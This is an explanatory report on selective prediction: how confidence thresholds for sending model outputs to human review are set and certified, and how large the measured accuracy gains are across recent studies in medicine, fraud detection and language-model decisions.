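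## How is the threshold set, and can the accuracy of retained outputs be guaranteed?

An organization can set the threshold to minimize its total costs, to keep the error rate among retained outputs under a limit, or to keep the share of outputs retained above a minimum. With enough labeled cases, it can also guarantee a limit on that error rate, either with a stated probability or on average. These guarantees hold only if future cases resemble the labeled ones, and certifying a strict limit requires hundreds or thousands of retained cases.

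### Three ways to state the aim

Suppose each wrongly sorted message costs the company $20 and each review costs $2. If the model has a probability r of being wrong about a message, using its answer costs 20r dollars on average. An alert costs $2, assuming the reviewer gets the message right. The alert is therefore cheaper when r is above 10%. For any cost of an alert A and cost of an error E, the company should

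raise an alert when r > A / E

Under Chow's rule, the company should retain an answer if using it costs less on average than the $2 cost of an alert. The model gave "technical" a probability of 92.5% for the customer who only reported a login problem. If that percentage is accurate, the chance of error is 7.5% and using the answer costs $1.50 on average, so the company should retain it. The answer for the message about the double charge has a 48.8% chance of error and would cost $9.76 on average, so that message should go to a reviewer. If reviewers themselves get 5% of messages wrong, an alert costs $3 instead of $2, and the cutoff for the chance of error rises to 15%.

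Applied this way, the rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just a good ranking. If the model is right on only 80% of the messages it scores at 92.5%, using those answers costs an average of $4 each, more than a review would, so the company should check them. The company can also set the threshold without relying on the percentages, by trying several on labeled messages and comparing the total costs. The filter in the earlier example raised 200 alerts and missed 32 errors, which would cost $1,040 per 1,000 messages, compared with $2,000 without a filter.

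Many organizations cannot measure the harm from an error and the harm from withholding an output on the same scale. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that with a self-driving car, it is hard to say how bad each handover to the driver is relative to a driving error. The other two aims do not require this comparison. One is to retain as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among them under a limit, and the other is to minimize that error rate while retaining at least a given share of cases.

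Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that all three aims lead to the same kind of rule, which retains cases whose chance of error is below a threshold and withholds those above it. If many cases lie exactly at the threshold, the system may have to retain a random share of them. A score that ranks cases correctly by their chance of error is therefore enough for any of the three aims, and only the threshold differs.

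When a limit applies to the overall error rate of retained outputs, the cutoff for a single output's chance of error is usually higher than that limit. Suppose 600 messages each have a 1% chance of error, 200 have a 5% chance and 200 have a 30% chance. Retaining the first two groups gives 16 expected errors in 800 messages, or 2%, so a company with a 2% limit can retain the messages with a 5% chance of error.

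A coverage floor is the easiest aim to meet because it requires no labels. To retain 80% of messages, the company can sort recent ones by confidence and set the threshold just above the lowest fifth. It needs labels only to measure how accurate the retained answers are.

### A guaranteed error limit, step by step

If a developer chooses the lowest threshold that meets the error limit on labeled cases the model did not train on, that threshold will often be too lenient. The developer has compared many thresholds on one sample, and the lowest one to meet the limit may have done so by luck.

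The 2017 procedure by Geifman and El-Yaniv adds a safety margin for chance. It works with any trained classifier and any confidence score.

1. The developer chooses an error limit, such as 2%, and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail, such as 0.1%. The program sorts the m labeled cases by confidence.
2. It places the threshold in the middle of the list and counts the retained cases, n, and the errors among them, k.
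3. It calculates an upper bound b on the true error rate. This is the rate at which k or fewer errors in n cases would have a probability of only δ/s, where s is the number of steps in the search:

   Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/s, summed over j from 0 to k

4. If b is below the limit, the program lowers the threshold to retain more cases. Otherwise it raises the threshold. Each move goes to the middle of the range still in question.
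5. After s steps, it returns the final threshold and the bound for it.

The range halves at each step, so 25,000 cases take only 15 steps. Dividing δ by the number of steps is meant to ensure that the chance of any bound failing stays below δ.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the procedure to ImageNet, using about 25,000 images to set the threshold and another 25,000 for testing, with δ set to 0.1%. These are the results for the ResNet-50 network.

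| Counted as correct | Error limit | Coverage | Error rate on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label in top five | 1% | 38.1% | 0.85% |
| Right label in top five | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |
| Right label in top five | 5% | 88.5% | 4.64% |
| Right label first | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| Right label first | 5% | 48.8% | 4.74% |
| Right label first | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% |

The 2% error rate for the top five labels was unprecedented in 2017. Newer networks make fewer errors, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the procedure does not depend on the network.

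The safety margin shrinks as the sample grows. For the 2% limit on the top five labels, the program retained about 14,800 labeled images and could accept an error rate of 1.81% among them. On CIFAR-100, it retained about 1,000 labeled images under the same limit and could accept 1.19%.

This is a high-probability guarantee. If 1,000 teams each ran the procedure on their own sample, at most about one should have a true error rate above its bound. The guarantee applies to the long-run error rate, not to each batch of outputs. If the true error rate is 2%, about one in 20 batches of 100 retained outputs would still contain five or more errors. The guarantee also assumes that the labeled cases and all future cases are independent draws from the same population. It covers only the overall error rate, and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language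 Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) shows that subgroups can exceed a limit that holds overall.

A weak point in the proof is that it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search uses earlier error counts to choose later thresholds. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this problem. A developer can fix a list of thresholds before seeing any labels and divide δ among all of them. The developer can also choose one threshold on a first labeled sample and certify it on a second, without dividing δ.

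### How many cases a guarantee needs

For a single threshold fixed in advance, the calculation is simple if none of the n retained cases is wrong. The equation for the upper bound becomes (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. To certify an error rate under 1% with 95% confidence, n must be large enough that 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The developer therefore needs 299 retained cases if none contains an error, 473 if one does, and 628 if two do.

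| Error limit | Retained cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Good filters often fail this test. If the true retained error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of seeing no errors in 299 cases is only 22%. A developer who expects a rate close to the limit should plan for a much larger sample. Testing several thresholds also requires more cases. With a fixed list of ten thresholds, each is allowed a tenth of the 5% risk of wrongly passing, which raises the requirement from 299 to 528 retained cases.

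Only retained cases count toward these totals. A service that retains 10% of its cases must collect almost 3,000 to get 299 retained ones, although it needs to label only those 299. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning, likewise derives a margin for the error rate that depends on the number of retained cases. By its formula, the margin for 50 retained cases is ±19 percentage points at 95% confidence.

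### Guarantees that hold on average

A guarantee on the average error rate can work with fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed a general method for limiting an average loss, meaning any numerical measure of error with a known maximum B. For each setting λ, the method averages the losses on n labeled cases and one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. It then chooses the least cautious λ for which

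(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The imaginary case stands in for the next real one, whose loss nobody knows yet. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a 1% limit requires at least 99 labeled cases, compared with 299 for 95% confidence.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the average is over both the possible labeled samples and the new case. One company's threshold can therefore give an error rate above the limit, as long as other possible samples would have led to stricter thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that marks polyps in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, which met the limit. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must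 have been above 10%.

The method assumes that the labeled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The number of missed polyp pixels meets this condition, because marking more pixels never increases it. The error rate among retained outputs does not meet it, because removing correct outputs can raise the rate. In the earlier example of ten ranked answers, system A's most confident answer was wrong, so raising the threshold to keep one answer instead of eight increased its error rate from 12.5% to 100%.

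*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such cases. To keep the error rate among retained outputs at or below a limit α, each retained error is scored 1 − α, each retained correct output −α, and each withheld output zero. The error rate is within the limit exactly when the average score is at most zero. Under a 10% limit, for example, nine correct outputs offset one error. The program picks the lowest threshold that meets this condition on the labeled sample. The guarantee is looser the more this choice depends on any single case, and Angelopoulos estimates that dependence by resampling the data.

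In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 labeled images and a 90% accuracy target, the correction estimated by resampling was only 0.006. Applying it raised accuracy on retained images from just below 90% to just above. A method with a high-probability guarantee was much more conservative, and its results varied more. The correction seems unimportant in this example, but there is no proof yet that the resampling estimate is reliable in general.

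A small correction also matters more at low coverage. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that an excess in the average loss can raise the error rate among retained outputs by that excess divided by coverage. An excess of 0.006 could add one percentage point to the error rate at 60% coverage and six points at 10%.

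Wang and colleagues also constructed a small artificial population where choosing the most lenient threshold that looks safe breaks the guarantee. With 25 labeled cases and a 20% limit, the exact error rate among retained outputs is 20.8%. This small violation disproves the claim that the method always meets its limit.

One solution starts from a stricter threshold, certified on separate data to keep errors below the limit by a margin. The program then lowers the threshold to admit a limited number of additional outputs, few enough that the error limit would still hold even if all of them were wrong. This method was tested on language models with a 20% error limit.

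| Model and questions | Uncertified: coverage, error rate | Certified start: coverage, error rate | After extension: coverage, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, CommonsenseQA | 99.96%, 16.0% | 67.3%, 5.4% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 63.8%, 20.2% | 37.2%, 9.9% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

In the first row, the model met the limit even when it answered almost everything, yet the certified method withheld 22% of its answers. Much of that loss came from the choice of starting threshold. When Wang and colleagues started from the most lenient threshold they could certify, coverage rose to 99.97%. On TriviaQA, where the models were closer to the limit, certification reduced coverage far more and withheld almost all of the smaller model's answers.

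The extension in the first row added about ten answers per 100 questions, and 23% of those were wrong. The overall error rate stayed under 20% only because the other answers were wrong much less often. Conventional tests with a high-probability guarantee also retained more answers than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons. For now, a developer who wants a guarantee has little reason to prefer the new method, which is more complicated.

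*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) combines the two techniques differently. It first withholds the least confident cases. For each remaining case, it gives a set of possible labels, such as "billing or technical", and limits how often the right label is missing. Larger sets can only reduce that kind of error, so the original method applies. But the method also requires new cases to be exchangeable with the labeled ones, and they no longer are if the selection threshold is set from the labeled cases alone. One version includes each new case when setting the threshold, which preserves the average guarantee but means recalculating every time. The other reuses one threshold and offers a high-probability guarantee. Both met their targets on two public datasets, with nearly identical results.

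*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proposes a single guarantee that covers the error rate of retained outputs, the coverage, and the net benefit after the cost of deferring cases.

### Reviewing 237 images to catch two errors

In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained a network to sort images of steel surfaces into six kinds of defect. It classified 268 of 270 test images correctly (99.3%). Their system sent an image to a person if the highest probability was below 0.90 or if the two highest were less than 0.10 apart. The second condition could never add a case, because when the highest probability is at least 0.90, the second highest is at most 0.10.

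| Highest probability | Images | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 0 |
| 0.90 or above | 33 | 0 |

The system sent 237 images for review, including both errors, and retained 33, all correct. The 100% accuracy on retained images is very weak evidence for the filter, because sending 237 images for review at random would have caught both errors 77% of the time. The 95% interval for accuracy on the retained images is 89.4% to 100%, so the test cannot show that the system was more accurate on them than on the full set. Even if reviewers correct both errors, the reviews are worthwhile only if correcting one error justifies more than about 118 reviews.

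A threshold of 0.60 looks far better, because it would have sent 14 images to review, caught both errors, and retained 256 images, all classified correctly. If Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya had fixed that threshold before the test, they could have concluded from the 256 correct answers, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among retained images was below 1.2%.

However, they used 0.60 only to group the results afterwards and did not propose it as a threshold. Anyone who has seen the test results can set the threshold just above the most confident error and report a retained accuracy of 100%. This works on any test set where some correct answers have higher confidence than all the errors, so the perfect score does not show how accurate the retained outputs will be on new images. If future errors follow the same confidence distribution as these two, a threshold just above the higher of the two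 would miss a third of them on average, because each new error has a one-in-three chance of ranking above both.

The test does give good evidence that the confidence scores are useful. Two errors placed at random would both fall among the 14 least confident images only about once in 400 times, although choosing the 0.60 threshold after seeing the results makes this figure somewhat too favorable. A factory could reasonably adopt 0.60 as a candidate threshold and test it on new images. To certify with 95% confidence that the error rate among retained images is under 1%, it would need about 299 retained images with no errors, which would require testing about 315 new images.

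### When the evidence gets old

A company that certifies a threshold once may find that its cases later change. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studied this problem in payment fraud, where the true label may arrive long after the decision. A model scores each transaction, and the system approves low scores, blocks high ones, and sends the rest to an analyst. To check the automated decisions, analysts also audit a random sample of transactions. The system may automate a range of scores only if

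upper bound on the error rate + (allowed change per period × average age of the audits) ≤ limit

The upper bound is calculated from the audited errors, as in the earlier calculations. The second term allows for a possible rise in the error rate since the audits, and the company must choose the size of this term in advance.

On one day in Deng's test, the system had 6,643 completed audits for the transactions it proposed to approve, and 85 of them (1.28%) had found fraud. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the system approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 transactions automatically. This made no allowance for any change in the fraud rate since the audits, which were 15.2 days old on average. Allowing for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day would have brought the total to 2.06%, and the system would have had to use a stricter threshold.

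Deng tested the method on e-commerce payments, card payments and Bitcoin transactions. The limit on fraud among approved transactions was 2% for e-commerce and Bitcoin and 0.1% for cards. The table shows the average share of transactions the system could automate as the allowance for change grew. A period is a day for e-commerce, an hour for cards, and a time step in the Bitcoin data.

| Allowed change per period, as a share of the limit | E-commerce | Cards | Bitcoin |
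|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Tightening the limit had an equally large effect. When Deng applied the 0.1% limit to all three datasets with no allowance for change, automation fell from 84.4% to zero for e-commerce and from 81.3% to 3.4% for Bitcoin. Fraud made up 3.7% and 6.3% of the test transactions in those two datasets, compared with 0.15% for cards, so the 0.1% limit was much harder to meet.

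Old evidence does not always prevent automation. On a fourth dataset, of synthetic bank account applications, the system automated 99.2% of cases with a 10% allowance, although Deng had predicted that automation would fall to zero. The audit results were so far below the limit that the allowance hardly mattered.

Slow labels and sparse audits also reduce automation. With 20% of Bitcoin transactions audited, automation fell from 75.3% when labels arrived immediately to 42.4% when they took seven periods. More audits provide more evidence but take up more of analysts' time. For e-commerce, analysts had to check 27% of transactions at a 5% audit rate, 23% at 10%, and 38% at 30%.

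Deng also proves that no amount of past evidence can guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about change. Until today's labels arrive, the audits received so far are equally consistent with all of today's automated decisions being right and with all of them being wrong. The company therefore has to set the allowance for change by judgment, and the guarantee depends on that choice. In simulations where the true error rate was slightly above the limit, the system wrongly authorized automation in at most 4% of trials when the allowance was correct, but in up to 61% when it was half the true value. Deng's audits and label delays were simulated too, so the study does not show how much a real fraud department could automate.

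## How large are the measured gains, and why do they differ?

In ten recent studies, the effect of filtering on accuracy ranged from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 48. Much of that spread comes from how many errors the model made before filtering and how many outputs the filter withheld. The rest depends on how well the confidence score ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones. Ambiguous cases, weak models, small samples and unfamiliar data all limit how well it does this. Recalibrating the scores usually changes little, because it leaves the outputs in nearly the same order.

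### Results side by side

Three of the studies concern medical diagnosis. Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect prostate cancer (*Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*). *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT* describes a model for finding cancer that has spread to the liver. Wang, Tsitsi and colleagues (2026) tried to recognize Parkinson's disease from tiny eye movements (*Microsaccade Dynamics During Visual Fixation as Markers for Parkinson's Disease*).

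Two other papers test language models on typed decisions, where the model reads a document and picks an answer from a fixed list instead of writing text. *Beveridge* (Jothi, 2026) introduces two such models, called Beveridge-Large and Beveridge-Pro here. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) independently tests a third, Laya. The other rows of the table come from the tests on mathematics problems, quiz questions, endoscopy images, brain scans and steel surfaces.

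| Task | Accuracy on all | Coverage | Retained accuracy | Gain (points) | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43% | 10% | 91% | 48 | 62% |
| Quiz questions, semantic entropy | 60.2% | 72.7% | 77.9% | 17.7 | 87% |
| Endoscopy images | 68.3% | 25% | 85.2% | 16.9 | 37% |
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 79.3% | 80.8% | 94.6% | 15.3 | 85% |
| Workflow decisions, Laya | 76.4% | 67.2% | 86.0% | 9.6 | 43% |
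| Applying written rules, Beveridge-Large | 85.6% | 76.8% | 94.7% | 9.1 | 44% |
| Business documents, Beveridge-Large | 93.0% | 86.9% | 98.9% | 5.9 | 46% |
| Liver metastases on CT (balanced accuracy) | 82% | 80% | 85% | 3 | |
| Parkinson's disease, polynomial SVM | 77.4% | | 79.3% | 1.9 | |
| Brain tumours on MRI | 96.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 67% |
| Steel defects | 99.3% | 12.2% | 100% | 0.7 | 0.8% |
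| Customer support requests, Beveridge-Pro | 88.0% | 98.8% | 88.3% | 0.3 | 33% |
| Parkinson's disease, linear SVM | 66.7% | | 60.4% | −6.3 | |

Eight of the ten studies report enough data to fill every column. The liver study gives only balanced accuracy for the patients it retained, so its alert precision is unknown. The Parkinson's study gives neither coverage nor alert precision. Typical gains are probably smaller than those in the table, because the ten studies are not a random sample and researchers whose filter achieves nothing have less reason to publish.

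A precise filter does not necessarily produce a large gain. On the brain scans, two thirds of the alerts flagged actual errors, but the model made so few errors that accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. On the endoscopy images, only 37% of alerts flagged actual errors, but accuracy rose by almost 17 points because the filter withheld three quarters of the images.

Coverage alone can explain differences as large as most of those in the table. Nandakishore measured Laya's accuracy on 1,000 decisions at several coverage levels, using the same model and ranking each time.

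| Coverage | Retained accuracy | Gain (points) | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.0% | 3.6 | 56% |
| 75% | 83.9% | 7.5 | 46% |
| 50% | 90.8% | 14.4 | 38% |
| 25% | 97.6% | 21.2 | 31% |

The first alerts flag the least reliable decisions, so more than half of these alerts catch an error. As the filter withholds more decisions, the accuracy gain keeps growing, but each additional alert is less likely to catch an error.

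### Prostate and liver scans

The prostate and liver studies are easier to compare because both models got about one case in five wrong and both filters withheld about a fifth of cases. The prostate filter raised accuracy by 15 points and the liver filter by 3. Perfect filtering would have raised it by almost 19 points on the prostate images and about 18 on the liver scans, so the prostate filter achieved 81% of the possible gain and the liver filter about 17%.

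Hao and colleagues used 2,303 images from 410 patients. They ran each image through their network 50 times with dropout on, and calculated confidence as 1 − D/0.25, where D is the variance of the 50 outputs and 0.25 is the largest variance possible. They rejected the 442 images with confidence below 0.8. Those images included 126 of the network's 128 missed cancers and 251 of its 350 false alarms, a total of 377 errors.

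Those figures are surprisingly good for a task with only two labels. If the network is only unsure about an image, its answer should be right about half the time, but it was right on just 15% of the rejected images. Reversing its answer on all of them would have raised accuracy on the full set to 92.8% without withholding anything. A filter with an alert precision of 50% would have gained about 7 points at this coverage, less than half the reported gain. Something besides uncertainty must have contributed, perhaps a group of patients whose scans the network consistently misclassified, or a mistake in the counts.

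The threshold also came from "repeated experiments", and the study had no separate test group, so the reported gain may be too high. Hao and colleagues kept each patient's images together when dividing the data for training and testing, which rules out one common source of inflated accuracy. But their comparison with a senior radiologist is uneven because the network's 94.6% accuracy excludes the images it rejected, while the radiologist's 90.8% covers all 2,303.

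The liver result looks more like what a doubt signal should produce, because balanced accuracy on the 20% of patients the filter set aside was 0.51, about the same as guessing. The model still ranked these patients better than chance. Given one with metastases and one without, it assigned the first a higher probability 74% of the time. Balanced accuracy was probably so low because almost all the uncertain patients fell on the same side of the model's cutoff, so a separate cutoff for this group might have recovered some correct answers.

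The gain for the retained patients is also uncertain. The 95% interval for balanced accuracy was 0.78 to 0.84 on all 733 patients and 0.81 to 0.89 on those retained. The gain could be small, but the overlap between the intervals does not rule out a real one, because both come largely from the same patients.

### When filtering changes the diagnosis

Wang and colleagues recorded the eyes of people looking at a dot. For each small involuntary eye movement, an algorithm estimated the probability that it came from someone with Parkinson's disease, and the average of a person's probabilities determined their diagnosis. The test covered 84 people, 46 of whom had the disease. The filter discarded movements whose probability fell within a set margin of 50%, and the margins ranged from 5 to 25 percentage points.

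Wang and colleagues tried this with nine algorithms. Accuracy rose for a random forest and for a support vector machine (SVM) with a polynomial kernel, which can separate the groups with a curved boundary. It hardly changed for two algorithms that already gave most movements probabilities far from 50%. It fell for others, including the linear SVM, which can only draw a straight boundary. The linear SVM's accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 60.4%, below the 63.1% that another model achieved using only age and sex.

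Filtering made the linear SVM less accurate because it then recognized only 27.9% of healthy people as healthy, down from 52.6%. People with Parkinson's made more of these eye movements and so supplied more of the training data, which seems to have biased the algorithm toward diagnosing the disease. When it correctly classified a healthy person's movement, it tended to give a probability of Parkinson's only slightly below 50%, so the filter discarded these movements first.

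Suppose 70 of a healthy person's 100 movements get a 46% probability of Parkinson's and the other 30 get 58%. The average is 49.6%, so the diagnosis is "healthy". If the filter discards everything between 45% and 55%, only the 30 remain, and the diagnosis changes to Parkinson's. Wang and colleagues tried giving both groups equal weight in training on two algorithms, and accuracy rose for both algorithms.

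Unlike the other filters in the table, this one removes pieces of evidence and then gives a new answer, so it can turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one.

Even the best result is weak evidence of a gain. An increase of 1.9 points is fewer than two people in 84, and it is the best of 45 combinations of algorithm and margin that Wang and colleagues tried. The filtered accuracy also can't be based on all 84 people, since 66 correct diagnoses would give 78.6% and 67 would give 79.8%. It could be 65 correct out of 82 (79.3%), if two people had no movements left after filtering. In that case, filtering would not have increased the number of correct diagnoses, because the polynomial SVM was already right about 65 people.

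### How many decisions can a company automate?

A company that automates decisions usually starts from the accuracy it needs, so Jothi measures the share of decisions that each system can handle on its own at a required accuracy. The calculation accepts answers for automation in order of confidence, starting with the highest, as long as their combined accuracy stays at or above the target. Answers with equal confidence are treated as one group.

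Jothi applied this measure to 10,238 answers about business documents, workflow decisions and the safety of user requests.

| System | Accuracy on all | Automated at 90% accuracy | Automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beveridge-Large | 87.0% | 93% | 76% |
| Beveridge-Pro | 86.0% | 90% | 69% |
| Jev, a commercial decision model | 81.1% | 77% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.2% | 71% | 0% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 81.4% | 74% | 0% |
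| Mistral Large 4 | 78.1% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma was slightly more accurate than Jev across all answers, but a company that needed 95% accuracy could automate 59% of decisions with Jev and none with Gemma. The general language models, including Gemma, wrote their own probabilities, and each gave the same top probability to between 23% and 67% of its answers. Fewer than 95% of those answers were right, so none of these models' decisions qualified for automation.

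The zeros exaggerate the difference, because a block of answers counts in full at 95.1% correct but not at all at 94.9%. They show that these written probabilities are too coarse for a strict target. A different signal, such as agreement among several sampled answers, might separate the good answers within the block.

The comparison also favors the Beveridge models. More than half of the answers came from a test that Jothi generated, using document types similar to those in the training data. The general models were given one style of prompt, with reasoning off or set to low. Beveridge-Large was right only 38% of the time on financial news topics, which it was not built for.

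### Five reasons why filters fall short

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot compare the retained accuracy of a real filter with that of a perfect filter at the same coverage. They call the difference the gap, and give an upper limit for it with five parts:

gap ≤ noise + model limits + ranking + small samples + training and shift

Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1. Let η be the probability that a case's true label is 1, and η_h the probability that the model's answer for that case is right. A is the set of retained cases, and B is an equally large set made up of the cases with the highest η_h. E_A and E_B are averages over those sets. The first four parts are then

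noise = E_A[1 − max(η, 1 − η)]

model limits = E_A[|η_h − η|]

ranking = E_B[η_h] − E_A[η_h]

small samples = C √(ln(1/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of test cases, δ is the probability that the limit fails, and C is a constant. The last part adds the effects of imperfect training and distribution shift.

Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, as with the customer message about both billing and a login problem. Rabanser and Papernot first tested its effect on artificial data made of two interlocking crescents of points. The more the crescents overlapped, the further the filter fell below perfect filtering. The filter also fell further below perfect filtering on CIFAR images that human labelers disagreed about.

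Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, was also tested on the exam questions in MMLU. Its excess AURC, which is the gap averaged over all coverages, was 0.018 on the quarter of questions where people and language models agreed most about the answer, and 0.316 on the quarter where they agreed least. Random filtering has an excess AURC of at most 0.37, so the confidence scores achieved at most 14% of the possible improvement on the low-agreement quarter. Some of those questions may simply be hard, so label noise may not explain the whole difference.

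Laya's labels are noisy. They come from another language model, whose new answers match its earlier ones only 73.5% of the time. Some of Laya's "errors" may be correct decisions that the other model got wrong, and no confidence score can reliably identify those cases.

Model limits are the extra errors a model makes because it is too simple for the task. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, Rabanser and Papernot found smaller gaps for larger networks. The gap also shrank when Gemma 3 went from 4 to 12 billion parameters, with excess AURC falling from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU and from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge.

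However, the larger model was also more accurate, scoring 74.5% on MMLU compared with 59.6% for the smaller model. For a model with accuracy a, the excess AURC of random filtering is −a ln a, or 0.31 for the smaller model and 0.22 for the larger. On both MMLU and ARC-Challenge, filtering by either model's confidence scores therefore achieved a little under two thirds of the possible improvement over random filtering, so the larger model was no better at identifying its wrong answers.

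The published formula for model limits mistakenly compares η_h with η. It should compare η_h with max(η, 1 − η), the best possible chance of being right. Suppose every case has a 20% chance of having the label 1, and the model always answers 1. Its accuracy is 20% at any coverage. At 20% coverage, a perfect filter would keep only the cases the model gets right, for 100% accuracy, so the gap is 80 points. The published formulas give 20 points for noise and none for model limits or ranking, which is 60 points too few. With the correction, model limits contribute the missing 60 points.

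After this correction, noise and model limits add up to exactly the retained error rate, so adding the ranking term counts some errors twice. The five parts are a useful checklist, but they can't be used to calculate what share of a gap comes from each part. Rabanser and Papernot also warn that the parts interact.

Small samples make both the measured gap and the threshold uncertain, and halving that uncertainty requires four times as many test cases. A developer who uses 100 cases to set a threshold for 80% coverage can expect the actual coverage to be off by about four points. For Laya's filter, Nandakishore chose a threshold that gave an error rate of 9.2% on one set of 1,000 decisions, under a limit of 10%, but the rate rose to 14.0% on another 1,000. The main cause was that the same decisions had been used both to adjust the confidence scores and to choose the threshold.

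The gap can also come from stopping training before the model reaches the lowest possible loss, or from distribution shift, when new cases differ from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot rotated and stretched the crescents, added blur and other damage to CIFAR images, and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. The gap grew as the changes became more severe. Jothi's customer support test may be similar, since it lay outside Beveridge-Pro's training. The model gave at least 80% confidence to 494 of 500 answers, and the filter withheld only six, four of which were right.

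Rabanser and Papernot also note that tied scores can widen the gap by as much as κ/n, where κ is the largest number of cases with the same score. This is negligible for most classifiers, but κ/n would be between 0.23 and 0.67 for the general language models in Jothi's test.

### Why recalibration rarely changes the ranking

A developer can improve a model's calibration and still have the same ranking errors. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number, T, before converting them to probabilities. With two labels, confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the difference between the two raw scores. The table shows three messages that a model sorted into "spam" and "not spam".

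| Message | Score difference d | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 95% | 82% |
| Second | 2 | 88% | 73% |
| Third | 1 | 73% | 62% |

All three confidences fall, but their order stays the same. Suppose the second most confident answer is wrong. At both temperatures, the error rate among retained messages is 0% with one message retained, 50% with two and 33% with three, so the risk-coverage curve is identical. However, a fixed threshold of 80% retains two messages at the first temperature and only one at the second.

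With three or more labels, applying a single temperature to every case can occasionally reverse the order of two cases by confidence. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one case has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, the first case has the higher confidence (57.6% against 51.2%). At a temperature of 3, the second does (42.8% against 41.1%). These reversals require an unusual combination of scores, so they have little effect on the whole curve.

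Laya is a good test because its confidence was so badly calibrated, averaging 55% when its accuracy was 77%. On held-out decisions, rescaling its confidence with a single temperature reduced the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 20.4 points to 3.7. AURC improved only from 0.0996 to 0.0938, so filtering by confidence achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over random filtering, up from about 67%.

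Calibration had a much larger effect on the results at a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.70 on the original scores kept 19% of decisions, and 99.5% of those were correct. After recalibration with isotonic regression, the method selected by Nandakishore's preregistered rule, the same threshold kept 67% of decisions, and 86.0% of those were correct. Lowering the threshold on the original scores could have produced nearly the same result.

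Some other kinds of recalibration can change the order of cases, though often for the worse. Isotonic regression replaces each confidence score with a value from a curve that never falls. A single curve cannot reverse the order of two cases, but it can give them the same value. Nandakishore fitted separate curves for different question types and answer positions, which can reorder cases, but AURC stayed almost the same, at 0.0993. The curves also raised some confidences to 100%, including one for a security incident whose severity Laya had misjudged.

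Histogram binning gives every case within a range the same score, so it loses the order of cases within that range. Vector and Dirichlet scaling adjust the labels separately, so they can reorder cases. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using these three methods for filtering, citing 2024 tests by Le-Coz and colleagues in which the methods ranked errors less well.

A larger improvement in ranking requires new information about each case. Rabanser and Papernot compared temperature scaling with an ensemble of five networks and with self-adaptive training, which revises doubtful labels while the network learns. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training reduced the gap slightly, and the ensemble reduced it most.

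A developer can also check how much information about likely errors a classifier's confidence score is missing. Rabanser and Papernot did this by training a small second network to predict when the classifier would be wrong from the classifier's internal features, using a theory that Gollakota and colleagues published in 2025. If the second network predicts errors better than the confidence score does, the score is missing information that could improve the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the second network could barely improve on the confidence scores. On CIFAR-100, it could improve substantially on the ordinary and temperature-scaled scores, but hardly on the other two. On the photographs of cars, it could improve noticeably on every score except the ensemble's.

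## When does filtering fail, and for whom?

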